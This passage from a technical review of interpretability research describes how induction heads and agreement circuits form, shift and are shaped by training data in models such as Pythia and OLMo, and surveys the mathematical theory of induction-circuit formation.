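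Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons for caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints of each large model, so changes that happened at different times could easily look simultaneous. Models might also learn a general ability to combine layers during this window, which would help other mechanisms besides induction. The one-layer result counts against that explanation in small models, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. The mechanism behind the gap may also change after the window, even though the gap itself stays constant.

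### The behaviour settles before the circuit does

Later studies found that mechanisms keep changing during training. Yao and colleagues report that Tigges and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models. The algorithms stayed the same, but the heads and MLPs that carried them out could change, as could the circuit's size.

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues followed one of these tasks, matching a verb to its subject, down to single neurons. They studied Pythia-1b and ten versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random starts. A model had to prefer *is* after "The key to the cabinet" and *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", and it scored only if it got both right. Through step 512 of 143,000, the models always preferred the singular, so their accuracy was below 2%. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, which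 fell to 91.7% by the end of training. Pythia-1b fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period. It made its late mistakes on prompts where the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, such as "The key to the cabinets".

For each checkpoint, the team ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by relevance patching and counted how many of the top neurons it took to control at least half of the agreement behaviour. This number tended to fall during the first half of training and then level off, though not smoothly. In Pythia-1b, the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These counts are approximate because the team tested only powers of two and interpolated. The neurons were more stable than the counts. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final checkpoint's set.

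Two of the ten smaller models were exceptions. Their neuron counts rose sharply at steps 83,000 and 123,000, the same steps where their training loss spiked. A circuit that has shrunk can therefore spread out again when training becomes unstable.

The attention heads changed more than the neurons. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 at first carried the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. Many neurons that had worked mainly through one of the layer-15 heads now worked through the layer-13 head. None of the eleven models had the same three most important heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

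In a separate analysis, Yao and colleagues pruned the final Pythia-1b by hand to the circuit of 18 neurons and one head mentioned earlier. They measured the circuit's effect on the agreement gap, the average log of the ratio between the right verb's probability and the wrong one's. The gap is normally 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced it by 78%, to 0.76. Replacing them with the activations from the sentence with the other subject moved the gap to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would move it to −3.48, so swapping the circuit's activations produced 83% of the full effect.

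Ten neurons act at the subject, where they respond mainly to plural nouns. The other eight act where the model predicts the verb, and some work against the correct verb. Almost all of the head's effect passes through a single direction in its output. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, but it failed on sentences with an adverb added before the verb. The circuit covers only the path through this head, and at least one other head carries some of the same information.

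Yao and colleagues do not know why the circuits shrink and move. They suggest that the first version forms from whatever features happen to be useful, and that a more specialised circuit then develops from it. They also note a similarity to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a simpler general solution.

### Early induction heads can drop out

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover among induction heads. The study covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only a few of many alternative MLPs. Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints of each model, on sequences of random tokens with one repeated pair. A head passed if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

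In each model, two thirds of the final induction heads had passed this test within the first 2% of training. But the earliest circuits differed from the final ones. The Jaccard index between the first and final sets, which is the share of their combined heads found in both, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the sets differed only because heads joined later. In Pythia and OLMoE, some early heads also dropped out. The two strongest early heads in OLMoE lost the pattern almost completely, falling from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1.

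Unstable circuit searches cannot explain this turnover, because Xu applied the same fixed test to every head. The exact overlap is less informative, because each circuit has so few heads that adding or removing one changes the overlap index considerably. The index ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold between 30 and 100.

Losing the attention pattern does not always mean leaving the mechanism. Some of the heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. Others became duplicate-token heads, like those in the IOI circuit. Xu ablated them and measured the change in accuracy on the repeated pairs, in percentage points:

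| Former induction heads | New role | Effect when the circuit formed | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in Pythia | attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| One in OLMoE | attention sink | not reported separately | −0.3 |
| One in OLMoE | duplicate-token head | not reported separately | −3.1 |

The head that became a duplicate-token head still contributed to induction, but the heads that became attention sinks did not. Another OLMoE head detected duplicates throughout training and never passed the induction test, yet ablating it lowered the score by 3.2 points. Both cases would fit the second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token. However, the finished models got only about 4–5% of these artificial examples right, so the final measurements are noisy. Xu also had only one training run of each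 model, and only OLMoE had heads that became duplicate detectors.

In Pythia, the number of heads that were attention sinks grew from 7 to 63 out of 128, and none stopped being a sink. In OLMo, sinks formed in a second abrupt change, long after induction. Three induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens, while the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens.

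### Which texts build an induction head?

Checkpoints show when a circuit changes, but not which training texts caused the change. An influence function estimates how a measurement of the model would change if one training text had counted slightly more. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this idea to single attention heads. If $f$ measures how well a head performs its function and $\theta_h$ are the head's own weights, the influence of a text $z$ is

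$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ contains the slope of the loss on $z$ with respect to each weight, and $\nabla f$ contains the slopes of the measurement. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far extra emphasis on $z$ can move the weights before the rest of the data counteracts it. Suppose the head had only one weight, with a curvature of 2, and that the slope was −0.4 for the loss on $z$ and 3 for the head's score. The influence would be −(−0.4) × ½ × 3 = 0.6, so giving $z$ more emphasis would strengthen the head. For real heads, the team approximated $H^{-1}$ one layer at a time.

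One study scored every training text from the period when induction heads emerge in four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, by its influence on those heads. The highest-ranked texts were full of repetition, and included XML with recurring tags, LaTeX, program code, database rows and nonsense strings such as *AczgAczgAczg*. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Texts that promoted one induction head usually promoted the others too, but overlapped much less with the texts that promoted other kinds of heads.

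Influence scores are only estimates, so the team tested them by retraining the models with changed data. When they ignored the gradients from the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads. But the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the changes, so the selected texts mainly affected how fast they formed.

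The influential texts were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. One would expect an even spread if similar texts are shuffled throughout the training data. In a more informative experiment, the team replaced the influential texts from steps 1,400–1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential texts from earlier or later steps. These worked too, and clearly better than random texts. Induction scores still rose noticeably when the team ignored a random 95% of the texts from those steps.

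Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that small contributions accumulate until the circuit forms, and that repetitive texts make it form sooner. This finding rules out a special batch of data as the trigger, but it does not explain why the score stays low for so long and then climbs quickly. That pattern must depend on how the weights respond to a steady supply of similar examples.

The team also used its results to make new training data. It gave the 2,000 most influential texts for the 14-million-parameter model to another language model, which extracted patterns and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16% by the end of the chosen period. For the 160-million-parameter model, these patterns worked better than patterns from the texts most influential for that model, which raised its score by only 3%.

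These experiments cover small models. The team also ranked texts for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them. The scores leave out indirect effects. A text may help an induction head by first strengthening the previous-token head it depends on, but the formula includes only the induction head's own weights.

### Training without a reward for copying

If repetition drives the formation of induction heads, removing the reward for copying should prevent them from forming. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in a model with a billion parameters in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens repeated an earlier pair in the text, they left its second token out of the loss. The model still read these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the total, but was not trained to predict them.

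In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the position that induction requires. In the modified model, trained without the reward for copying, only one head did, and there was no sudden transition. By the end of training, the modified model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Less training signal did not cause this gap. When training instead ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy at step 5,000 was 93.5%, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the modified model.

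This effect is much stronger than the one Chen, Luo and Pan found by removing the most influential texts. The two results are compatible if repetition is so common that no small set of texts is essential. Copying helps predict nearly a third of the tokens, so deleting the most repetitive 10% of texts leaves plenty of examples.

Chen, Luo and Pan found that strengthening induction heads improved the models' use of context, measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. They took this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. But Şahin and colleagues found that this measure mostly reflects copying. When they calculated it only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump and did about as well as the modified one.

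They also tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The modified model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt contained the answer, the modified model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Neither model did well, but most induction heads seem unnecessary for this kind of learning.

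In another experiment, the team took activations containing previous-token information from a partly trained model and inserted them into a model with random weights. The highest induction score among that model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that now scored highest were also among the top five after ordinary training from the same random weights. The data may therefore cause induction heads to form, while the random starting weights help determine which heads become induction heads.

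### Susceptibilities and patterning

Another method measures how parts of a trained model respond to small changes in its data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares this to shining light on a material and inferring its structure from what it absorbs. A part's susceptibility is its response to a slight increase in the emphasis on one token in one context.

To measure this, a program samples many sets of weights $w$ close to the trained ones, favouring those with a low loss. For an attention head $C$, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in the average loss when only that head's weights change. If $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$, and $L(w)$ is the average loss, the susceptibility is

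$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

If disturbing an induction head harms the prediction of repeated tokens more than other predictions, the covariance for those tokens is positive and their susceptibility is negative. Giving them more weight in the data would then reduce how much the head could change without raising the loss. A susceptibility thus estimates how tightly the data would constrain a head, unlike an influence function, which estimates how well the head would perform after a change in the data.

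Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 groups of tokens with similar values, such as exponents in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. About half of the groups matched sparse-autoencoder features from a larger Pythia model. This suggests the method can detect many kinds of structure, but the researchers did not try to control any of them by changing the training data.

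Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used susceptibilities to choose training data. Let $\chi$ be a matrix with one row per head and one column per token. If $dh$ is a small change in the emphasis on each token, the heads respond by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Patterning reverses the question and asks which change in the data would produce a desired response:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

If any change in the data produces a given response, the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest one. The matrix $\chi$ also splits into pairs of patterns, one over tokens and one over heads. Reweighting the tokens along one pattern changes the heads along its partner.

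Wang and Murfet tried this on a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. One pair linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. They trained four new models at each of four settings, with the tokens most strongly tied to that circuit counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Almost no induction heads formed when those tokens counted for nothing. The heads formed earlier and became stronger when the tokens counted two or four times as much. The normal models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models at the fourfold setting often had three.

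The prediction was correct in both directions, but induction is an easy case. Şahin and colleagues suppressed most induction heads with a simple rule about repeated pairs, without measuring susceptibilities. The susceptibility method would be more useful for circuits whose triggering texts nobody can guess.

A second experiment was closer to that case. Small transformers were trained to recognise correctly nested brackets, but the training data contained no sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. Wang and Murfet measured which examples most constrained each solution, then added similar ones. One set of added examples was meant to make the nesting solution less favourable, and all 100 models trained with it learned to count. Another set was meant to favour nesting, and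 it raised average accuracy on the missing sequences from 0.31 to 0.50, so more models checked the nesting.

Wang and Murfet expected the second set to constrain the counting solution more tightly, but it loosened the constraints on both solutions, and on nesting more than on counting. They suggest that the formula, which assumes very small changes in the data, may not hold for changes this large.

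### A head start that lasts 100 billion tokens

In most of these experiments, the data changed when a circuit formed or how strong it became. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tested whether a faster start has lasting benefits. They trained two models with 1.485 billion parameters from the same starting weights on the same 100 billion tokens, varying only the order of the texts. One model trained first on 1.2 billion tokens of text selected to build the induction mechanism, while the other trained on those texts at various points during the run.

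The team used mechanistic data attribution in a smaller model to select the texts. The first texts exercised both the link to the previous token and the matching step, while later texts mainly exercised matching. Which texts worked best depended on the stage of training. In a separate comparison, texts chosen using a checkpoint where the circuit was still forming led to 2.6% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than texts chosen using the finished smaller model.

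The matching step developed earlier in the model that saw the selected texts first. After 82 billion tokens, this model already predicted new text as well as the other did after 100 billion, and it stayed ahead until the end of training. The new order also gave better results in shorter runs of 3 billion tokens from three random starts, but the team trained only one pair of models to 100 billion.

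The improvement in prediction lasts, but the difference in the induction circuit does not. The improvement could come from the circuit forming early, which may help the model learn other things sooner. But moving the selected texts to the start also removed them from the rest of training, so the first model's later data were slightly different, which could also explain the improvement. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

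Together, the retraining experiments provide strong evidence that repetition causes induction heads to form and affects how soon they do. They provide less evidence about the turnover that Xu and Yao and colleagues observed, because they mostly tracked the strength of a known type of head, not which heads replaced others. They also concentrated on circuits whose purpose researchers already understood. To find the texts behind the shrinking agreement circuit, for example, a team would need to measure the influence of texts at several checkpoints and then retrain the model without the influential ones.

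### Training a finished model further

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Work by Orgad and colleagues on harmful answers suggests that fine-tuning can make the weights behind a behaviour more separate from the rest of the model, and that it can largely undo the effect of deleting those weights.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues took 512 facts that their finished model could recall when asked directly but tended not to use in natural text. They then trained copies of the model on another 25 million tokens each and tested them with a wording not used in this training. The copy trained on unrelated facts chose the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the copy trained on the bare facts and 93% for the copy trained on the facts in natural text. Most of the gain therefore came from using knowledge that the model already had. The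 test measured only answers, so it does not show whether fine-tuning changed the circuit that retrieves a fact or the parts of the model that use that circuit's output.

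## Can mathematics predict how a copying circuit forms?

The experiments with training data don't explain why induction heads appear suddenly even though repetitive texts arrive steadily throughout training. Nobody can derive this sudden appearance from the equations of a full language model, but in models small enough to analyse, researchers have worked out which weights grow, in what order, and roughly how long it takes. The theory of the induction circuit is more advanced than that of any other circuit, though every result depends on simplifying the model, the data or the training.

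### Four earlier results

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, generated sequences from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, with one change. In each sequence, a few trigger characters always had the same successor, which the program chose afresh for the next sequence. A two-layer transformer predicted these successors with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one layer. To analyse the learning, the team froze the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at random values. The induction circuit then depended on three trainable matrices, each of which works as a memory for pairs of vectors:

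$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ gives roughly $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and the terms stored under other vectors nearly vanish. In the copying circuit, the first layer's key matrix has to link each position to the one before. The second layer's key matrix has to link each token to its copied version, and that layer's output matrix has to link each retrieved token to its logit.

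Bietti and colleagues proved that three steps of gradient descent can store all of these links. The proof assumes unlimited data and trains one matrix at a time, starting with the output matrix and ending with the first layer's keys. The first step works even though attention is still spread evenly over the text. In a simple case with $K$ equally likely answers, a step of size $\eta$ from zero gives

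$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k} w_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top$$

where $w_k$ raises the logit of answer *k*, $\mu_k$ is the average input when *k* is right, and $\bar\mu$ is the average input overall. Anything unrelated to the answer cancels in the subtraction. The right answer is certain to appear earlier in the text, while other tokens are no more common than usual, so the answer is what remains. When the team trained the three matrices together, the key matrices likewise learned nothing until the output matrix had made progress.

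Reddy (2023) left out the weight matrices and described an induction head's attention scores directly with three adjustable numbers. In this model, learning depends on the data in ways that experiments with transformers had already found. For example, it helps if items are rare overall but recur within a sequence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later derived three numbers from the weights and points out that they correspond exactly to Reddy's. Reddy assumed the form of the circuit, so the model could not explain why gradient descent produces it.

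Muşat and colleagues report that Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can learn to continue Markov chains from the context. In these sequences, each symbol depends only on earlier ones that the chain specifies. The proof also assumes that the model is trained in stages, starting from zero weights. It uses a "disentangled" model, which stores each layer's output in separate entries of the residual stream instead of adding it to what is already there.

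*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), by Edelman and colleagues, used chains built from two to eight different symbols, with transition probabilities that kept changing, so memorising them was useless. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), the models learned in phases. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then counted how often each symbol had appeared, and finally counted what had followed the current symbol. After *A B A B A C A*, the second strategy favours *A*, while the third favours *B*, which has followed *A* twice. An induction head that attends to all the earlier continuations can make the best possible prediction. The theory in Edelman and colleagues' paper also starts from zero weights and merges the query and key matrices into one.

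### Nineteen numbers instead of thousands of weights

Muşat and colleagues dropped the separate training stages. Their task lists *N* pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one item and asks for its label:

$$a_1\,b_1\;\;a_2\,b_2\;\ldots\;a_N\,b_N\;\;a_q \;\rightarrow\; b_q$$

Every item and label is a random vector of *D* numbers, so the model cannot memorise pairs. Each item also has a random position vector $p_i$, and its label has $Mp_i$, where the fixed matrix $M$ swaps the two halves of the vector. The first layer can therefore learn which item belongs to which label, but it cannot learn to attend to a fixed place in the list.

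The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It is disentangled, merges the query and key matrices into one, and has no value matrices. Each input has $2D$ entries, and each layer doubles the length of the vector. The two attention matrices have $4D^2$ and $16D^2$ weights and the output matrix has $8D^2$, for a total of $28D^2$, or 28,672 weights when *D* = 32.

The team proved that only 19 numbers are needed to describe all these weights at any point in training. The proof makes three assumptions:

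- All weights start at zero.
- Every step uses the average gradient over all possible data, not a sample.
- Rotating all the items and labels together, or all the positions, leaves the data equally likely.

The last assumption does most of the work. Let $G$ be a $D \times D$ block of the average gradient that connects items or labels with one another. Rotating the data by a matrix $E$ turns this block into $EGE^\top$. But the rotated data are statistically the same as the original data, so the average gradient cannot have changed:

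$$G = EGE^\top \quad\text{for every rotation or reflection } E$$

If $E$ reverses the sign of one coordinate, it reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that row and column of $G$, so those entries must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, it swaps two diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. $G$ is therefore a single number times the identity matrix.

A block that connects items with positions must be zero, because reversing only the positions reverses its sign. A block that connects positions with positions can have two parts, one proportional to the identity and one to $M$. The first attention matrix is thus

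$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1 I & 0\\ 0 & \alpha_2 I + \alpha_3 M\end{pmatrix}$$

with three free numbers. The second has 12 and the output matrix has 4. Zero weights have this structure, and every update preserves it, so it lasts throughout training.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large when the team trained the model, and together they form an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to its own item in the first layer.
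- β makes the repeated item attend, in the second layer, to the label that has copied a matching item.
- γ makes the model output the label it has retrieved.

Training only these three gave almost the same loss curve, slightly faster. The evidence that the other 16 are unnecessary is experimental and not part of the proof. The team also trained a more standard attention-only transformer from random weights. Its matrices had the same simple pattern with some noise, which suggests that the result does not depend entirely on the simplified design.

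### A long wait and a sudden rise

To calculate how long the circuit takes to form, Muşat and colleagues allowed only α, β and γ to change. They also made all the input vectors perpendicular, replaced training steps with continuous time, and always asked about the last pair. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1} + \frac{\gamma^2(s^2+2N-1)}{(s+2N-1)^2}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right)$$

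The fraction $s/(s+2N-1)$ is the share of attention that goes to the right label. At the start $s = 1$, so the share is $1/2N$. While the circuit is weak and *N* is large, gradient descent approximately follows

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{\gamma\,e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{\beta\gamma\,e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}$$

The order of growth follows from these equations, whereas Bietti and colleagues imposed the same order in their proof. Only γ can grow at first, because the untrained attention layers return an average of the whole list, which contains a little of the right label. Once the model outputs some of what it retrieves, better matching in the second layer reduces the loss, so β grows. Better copying in the first layer helps only after that, so α grows last.

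The team proved that γ reaches ½ after a time proportional to *N*, while β and then α take a time proportional to *N*². Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. Simulations of the three-number model matched these results.

Reaching ½ is only an early step, however. With 100 pairs and all three numbers at ½, the right label still gets only about 0.5% of the attention, barely more than at the start. The approximate equations suggest that α and β then shoot up at a time of about 2.5*N*², because the factor $e^\alpha$ makes growth faster as α rises. With 100 pairs, the loss falls from 1 to about 0.995 early on, hardly changes until a time of about 25,000, and then drops quickly. At least in this small model, a steady supply of similar examples is enough to produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

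The quadratic rule does not carry over to ordinary language models. Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on web text and also examined Pythia models, covering sizes from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If each update uses *B* passages of *C* tokens, they found that induction heads begin to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates, whatever the size of the model. Doubling the length of the passages reduces the number of updates by about 35% and raises the number of tokens by about 30%. The theoretical task has one question and one useful pair in each list, so extra pairs are only distractions. A longer passage of real text contains more tokens to predict and more repeated phrases. The theorem also averages over all data at every step, so it cannot represent the benefit of seeing more tokens per update.

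### From one task to a family of tasks

In July 2026, the same first author and three colleagues replaced this single task with a whole class. Musat and colleagues call them block-list tasks. The model sees a list of short blocks of tokens and has to continue the last one:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a pair | [*a b*] [*c d*] [*a*] | *b* |
| Match a longer phrase | [*a b c*] [*a d e*] [*a b*] | *c* |
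| Follow two links | [*a b*] [*b c*] [*a*] | *c* |

Indirect object identification also fits this form. Random gaps between the positions of the blocks represent irrelevant text. Some tokens are common and usually appear with a particular other token, as *Alan* might with *Turing*. Others are so rare that the model never sees them twice.

The earlier symmetry argument still works, with relabelling in place of rotation. If every token in a prompt changes its name consistently, and partners stay partners, the task is the same. The average gradient must therefore treat all tokens alike. For four tokens in two partner pairs, a block of it must have the form

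$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c&c\\ b&a&c&c\\ c&c&a&b\\ c&c&b&a\end{pmatrix}$$

where *a* links a token to itself, *b* links it to its partner and *c* links it to everything else. Centring the embeddings, so that they average to zero, removes the *c* part. An attention head can thus learn to look for the same token or for its partner. By a similar argument, it can use positions only to look at its own position or a fixed number of steps back within a block.

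Each head can apply these operations to the original tokens or to anything that earlier heads have copied. The possible combinations form what the team calls an invariant manifold, here a flat, low-dimensional region of the space of weights. Once the weights are in this region, they stay there throughout training. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the region has 28 dimensions, with 4 for the first layer, 16 for the second and 8 for the output. This is more than the earlier 19 because the model can now also use memorised partners.

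### How memorising holds back the induction circuit

In a two-layer model trained to recall pairs, only four of the 28 directions grew noticeably. Three were the α, β and γ of the induction head. The fourth, δ, linked each common token directly to its usual partner, and it grew first. The team tested these roles by deleting all the other directions:

| Directions kept | Accuracy on new pairs shown in the prompt | Accuracy on memorised pairs |
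|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 77% | 22% |
| α, β and γ | 75% | 10% |
| δ | 1% | 99% |
| α, β, γ and δ | 76% | 14% |

The whole model did badly on memorised pairs, even though δ alone was almost perfect. The prompt in that test did not contain the right pair, so the induction circuit probably retrieved something irrelevant that outweighed the memorised answer.

Memorising also slows the growth of the induction circuit. Once the model can answer a question from memory, that question produces almost no loss, and so almost no gradient for anything else. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of questions about rare tokens, and $f_v$ the fraction of questions about common tokens where the answer is not the usual partner, as when the text is about the mathematician Alan Baker. Musat and colleagues proved that strong memorisation multiplies the gradient for the induction circuit by about

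$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If 10% of the questions are about rare tokens and 20% of the rest have an unusual answer, the induction circuit gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of the gradient it would get if the model had memorised nothing. If every question has its usual answer, the circuit gets almost none. The formula is accurate for large vocabularies, provided the usual partner does not appear elsewhere in the prompt. The experiment above is a weak test because 90% of its tokens were rare, so the formula predicts a reduction of only 10%.

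Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears *b* times in a long list, the gradient for the induction circuit is about *b* times larger, because each copy provides the same evidence and the distractors cancel out on average. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports consistent experiments, in which models tended to skip the pair-memorising phase when items from the relevant class appeared more often in each sequence.

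The two theorems replace a loose observation about natural text with quantities that researchers could measure. They describe how strong the gradient is at a given moment, but not when the circuit forms.

### Which induction circuit wins?

An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers, so a three-layer model with one head per layer can build it in three ways. Musat and colleagues tested whether the starting weights determine which one forms. They varied the weight that lets layer 2 match on what layer 1 has copied and the weight that lets layer 3 match on what layer 2 has copied. All the other weights started at zero. They trained the model several thousand times and then checked which circuit worked best by itself.

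| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting weights that favour this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | both links strong |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | a stronger link from layer 1 to layer 2 |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | a strong link from layer 2 to layer 3 |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins when its own parts start largest. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 also benefits from a link it does not use, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seems to need a strong start for one of its rival's links as well as its own.

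The team attributes this to circuits helping or hindering one another. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share a previous-token head, so strengthening one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs the two later layers for different jobs. A strong link from layer 2 to layer 3 may therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and allow the one in layers 1 and 2 to form. The results fit this explanation, since a tiny change in the starting weights could switch the winner between competing circuits, while the change between the two cooperating circuits was gradual.

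These runs show that starting weights can determine the winner, as Şahin and colleagues' transplant experiment suggested, but they don't provide a formula for predicting it. The program forced the weights back onto seven chosen directions after every step, so a model with all its weights free might behave differently.

The team calls α, β, γ and δ a winning ticket, in the sense of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because training them alone closely reproduced the full two-layer model's learning. But each of the four is a pattern across many weights, so a mask that selects individual weights could not pick out this ticket.

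### Finding circuits with the same coordinates

The directions of the manifold can also help to find circuits in a trained model. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer models to follow two links, as in the last example in the table of tasks. They kept only the part of the weights that lies on the manifold, which here has 1,428 dimensions. They then repeatedly deleted the direction whose removal raised the loss least, until any further deletion would have raised it too much.

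| What remains | Accuracy of model 1 | Accuracy of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| The 1,428 directions | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| The circuit found (7 and 5 directions) | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| The four textbook directions | 59.4% | 71.9% |

The four textbook directions copy the previous token, follow each of the two links, and output the result. The mechanism also includes extra directions that reduce attention to irrelevant tokens, and a search over whole heads would miss them. In the first model, these extra directions account for 33 percentage points of accuracy.

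This description is more precise than what most circuit searches give, because each direction has a known meaning and a known place in the weights. But the method works only if researchers already know the symmetries of the task. So far, it has found circuits in models built for tasks that the theory covers.

### What happens without the assumptions?

| Assumption | Without it |
|---|---|
| The weights start at zero, or elsewhere on the manifold | The proofs do not apply. Random starting weights almost never lie exactly on it. |
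| Each step averages over all possible data | Every batch pushes the weights slightly off course. Experiments with ordinary batches still found the predicted pattern, with some noise. |
| Rotating the items and labels changes nothing (2025 paper) | The 19 numbers are no longer enough. The 2026 paper needs only the weaker symmetry of relabelling. |
| All partner pairs are interchangeable | Each new kind of relationship adds directions. If partners have a fixed order, a head has five token operations instead of two. |
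| The gaps between blocks are random | Distances between blocks become informative, and the proof no longer rules out weights that use them. |
| Rare tokens get new random vectors in every sequence | The model can start to memorise them. |
| Embeddings are perpendicular and centred | Tokens interfere with each other. Without centring, the manifold is only approximately invariant. |
| Queries and keys share one matrix | The theory must track two matrices that affect each other's gradients. The 2026 paper only sketches how. |
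| Value and output matrices stay fixed | Heads can learn to mix information about tokens and positions. This case too has only a sketch. |

The timing result depends on the extra conditions listed earlier, most importantly that only α, β and γ can change. In the simulations that confirm it, only these three can change as well.

The assumption that tokens are interchangeable is probably the hardest to relax for real language. The manifold is small because the task has many symmetries. If every word had its own pattern of relationships, no relabelling would leave the data unchanged. The theorem would still be true, but the manifold would include every possible setting of the weights.

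Another difficulty is that the fixed value and output matrices keep everything the heads copy in separate parts of the residual stream, and the number of parts grows exponentially with depth. A model with *L* layers of *H* heads needs $(H+1)^L$ parts. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 23 trillion, but its residual stream has only 768 entries. A real model has to store much of this information in superposition, where the separation is only approximate.

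Musat and colleagues also argue that the result extends to models with MLPs and layer normalisation, if those parts have a matching structure. Their argument for MLPs has a gap, because they treat a shift in position as if it only reordered the neurons. A shift rotates the position vectors, and applying a neuron's nonlinear function before a rotation does not generally give the same result as applying it after. For example, rotating (1, 0) by half a turn and then replacing negative values with zero gives (0, 0), while the opposite order gives (−1, 0). The argument is sounder for neurons that each represent a token, because relabelling the tokens does only reorder those neurons.

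The most important gap concerns how training reaches the manifold. Musat and colleagues proved that weights on the manifold stay there, but they say they did not prove that training draws other weights towards it. The first property does not imply the second. A ball rolling exactly along the top of a ridge stays on the ridge, but the slightest push sends it down the side.

The experiments suggest that training pulls weights toward the manifold. In the two-layer model, the weights became more aligned with the manifold as training went on. In the five-layer models, discarding the part of the weights that lay off the manifold did not reduce accuracy. Ordinary training starts from random weights, so the theory's relevance to it depends on this pull. The only evidence for the pull so far comes from small attention-only models on artificial tasks.

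## How far do existing theories explain which circuits a real model learns?

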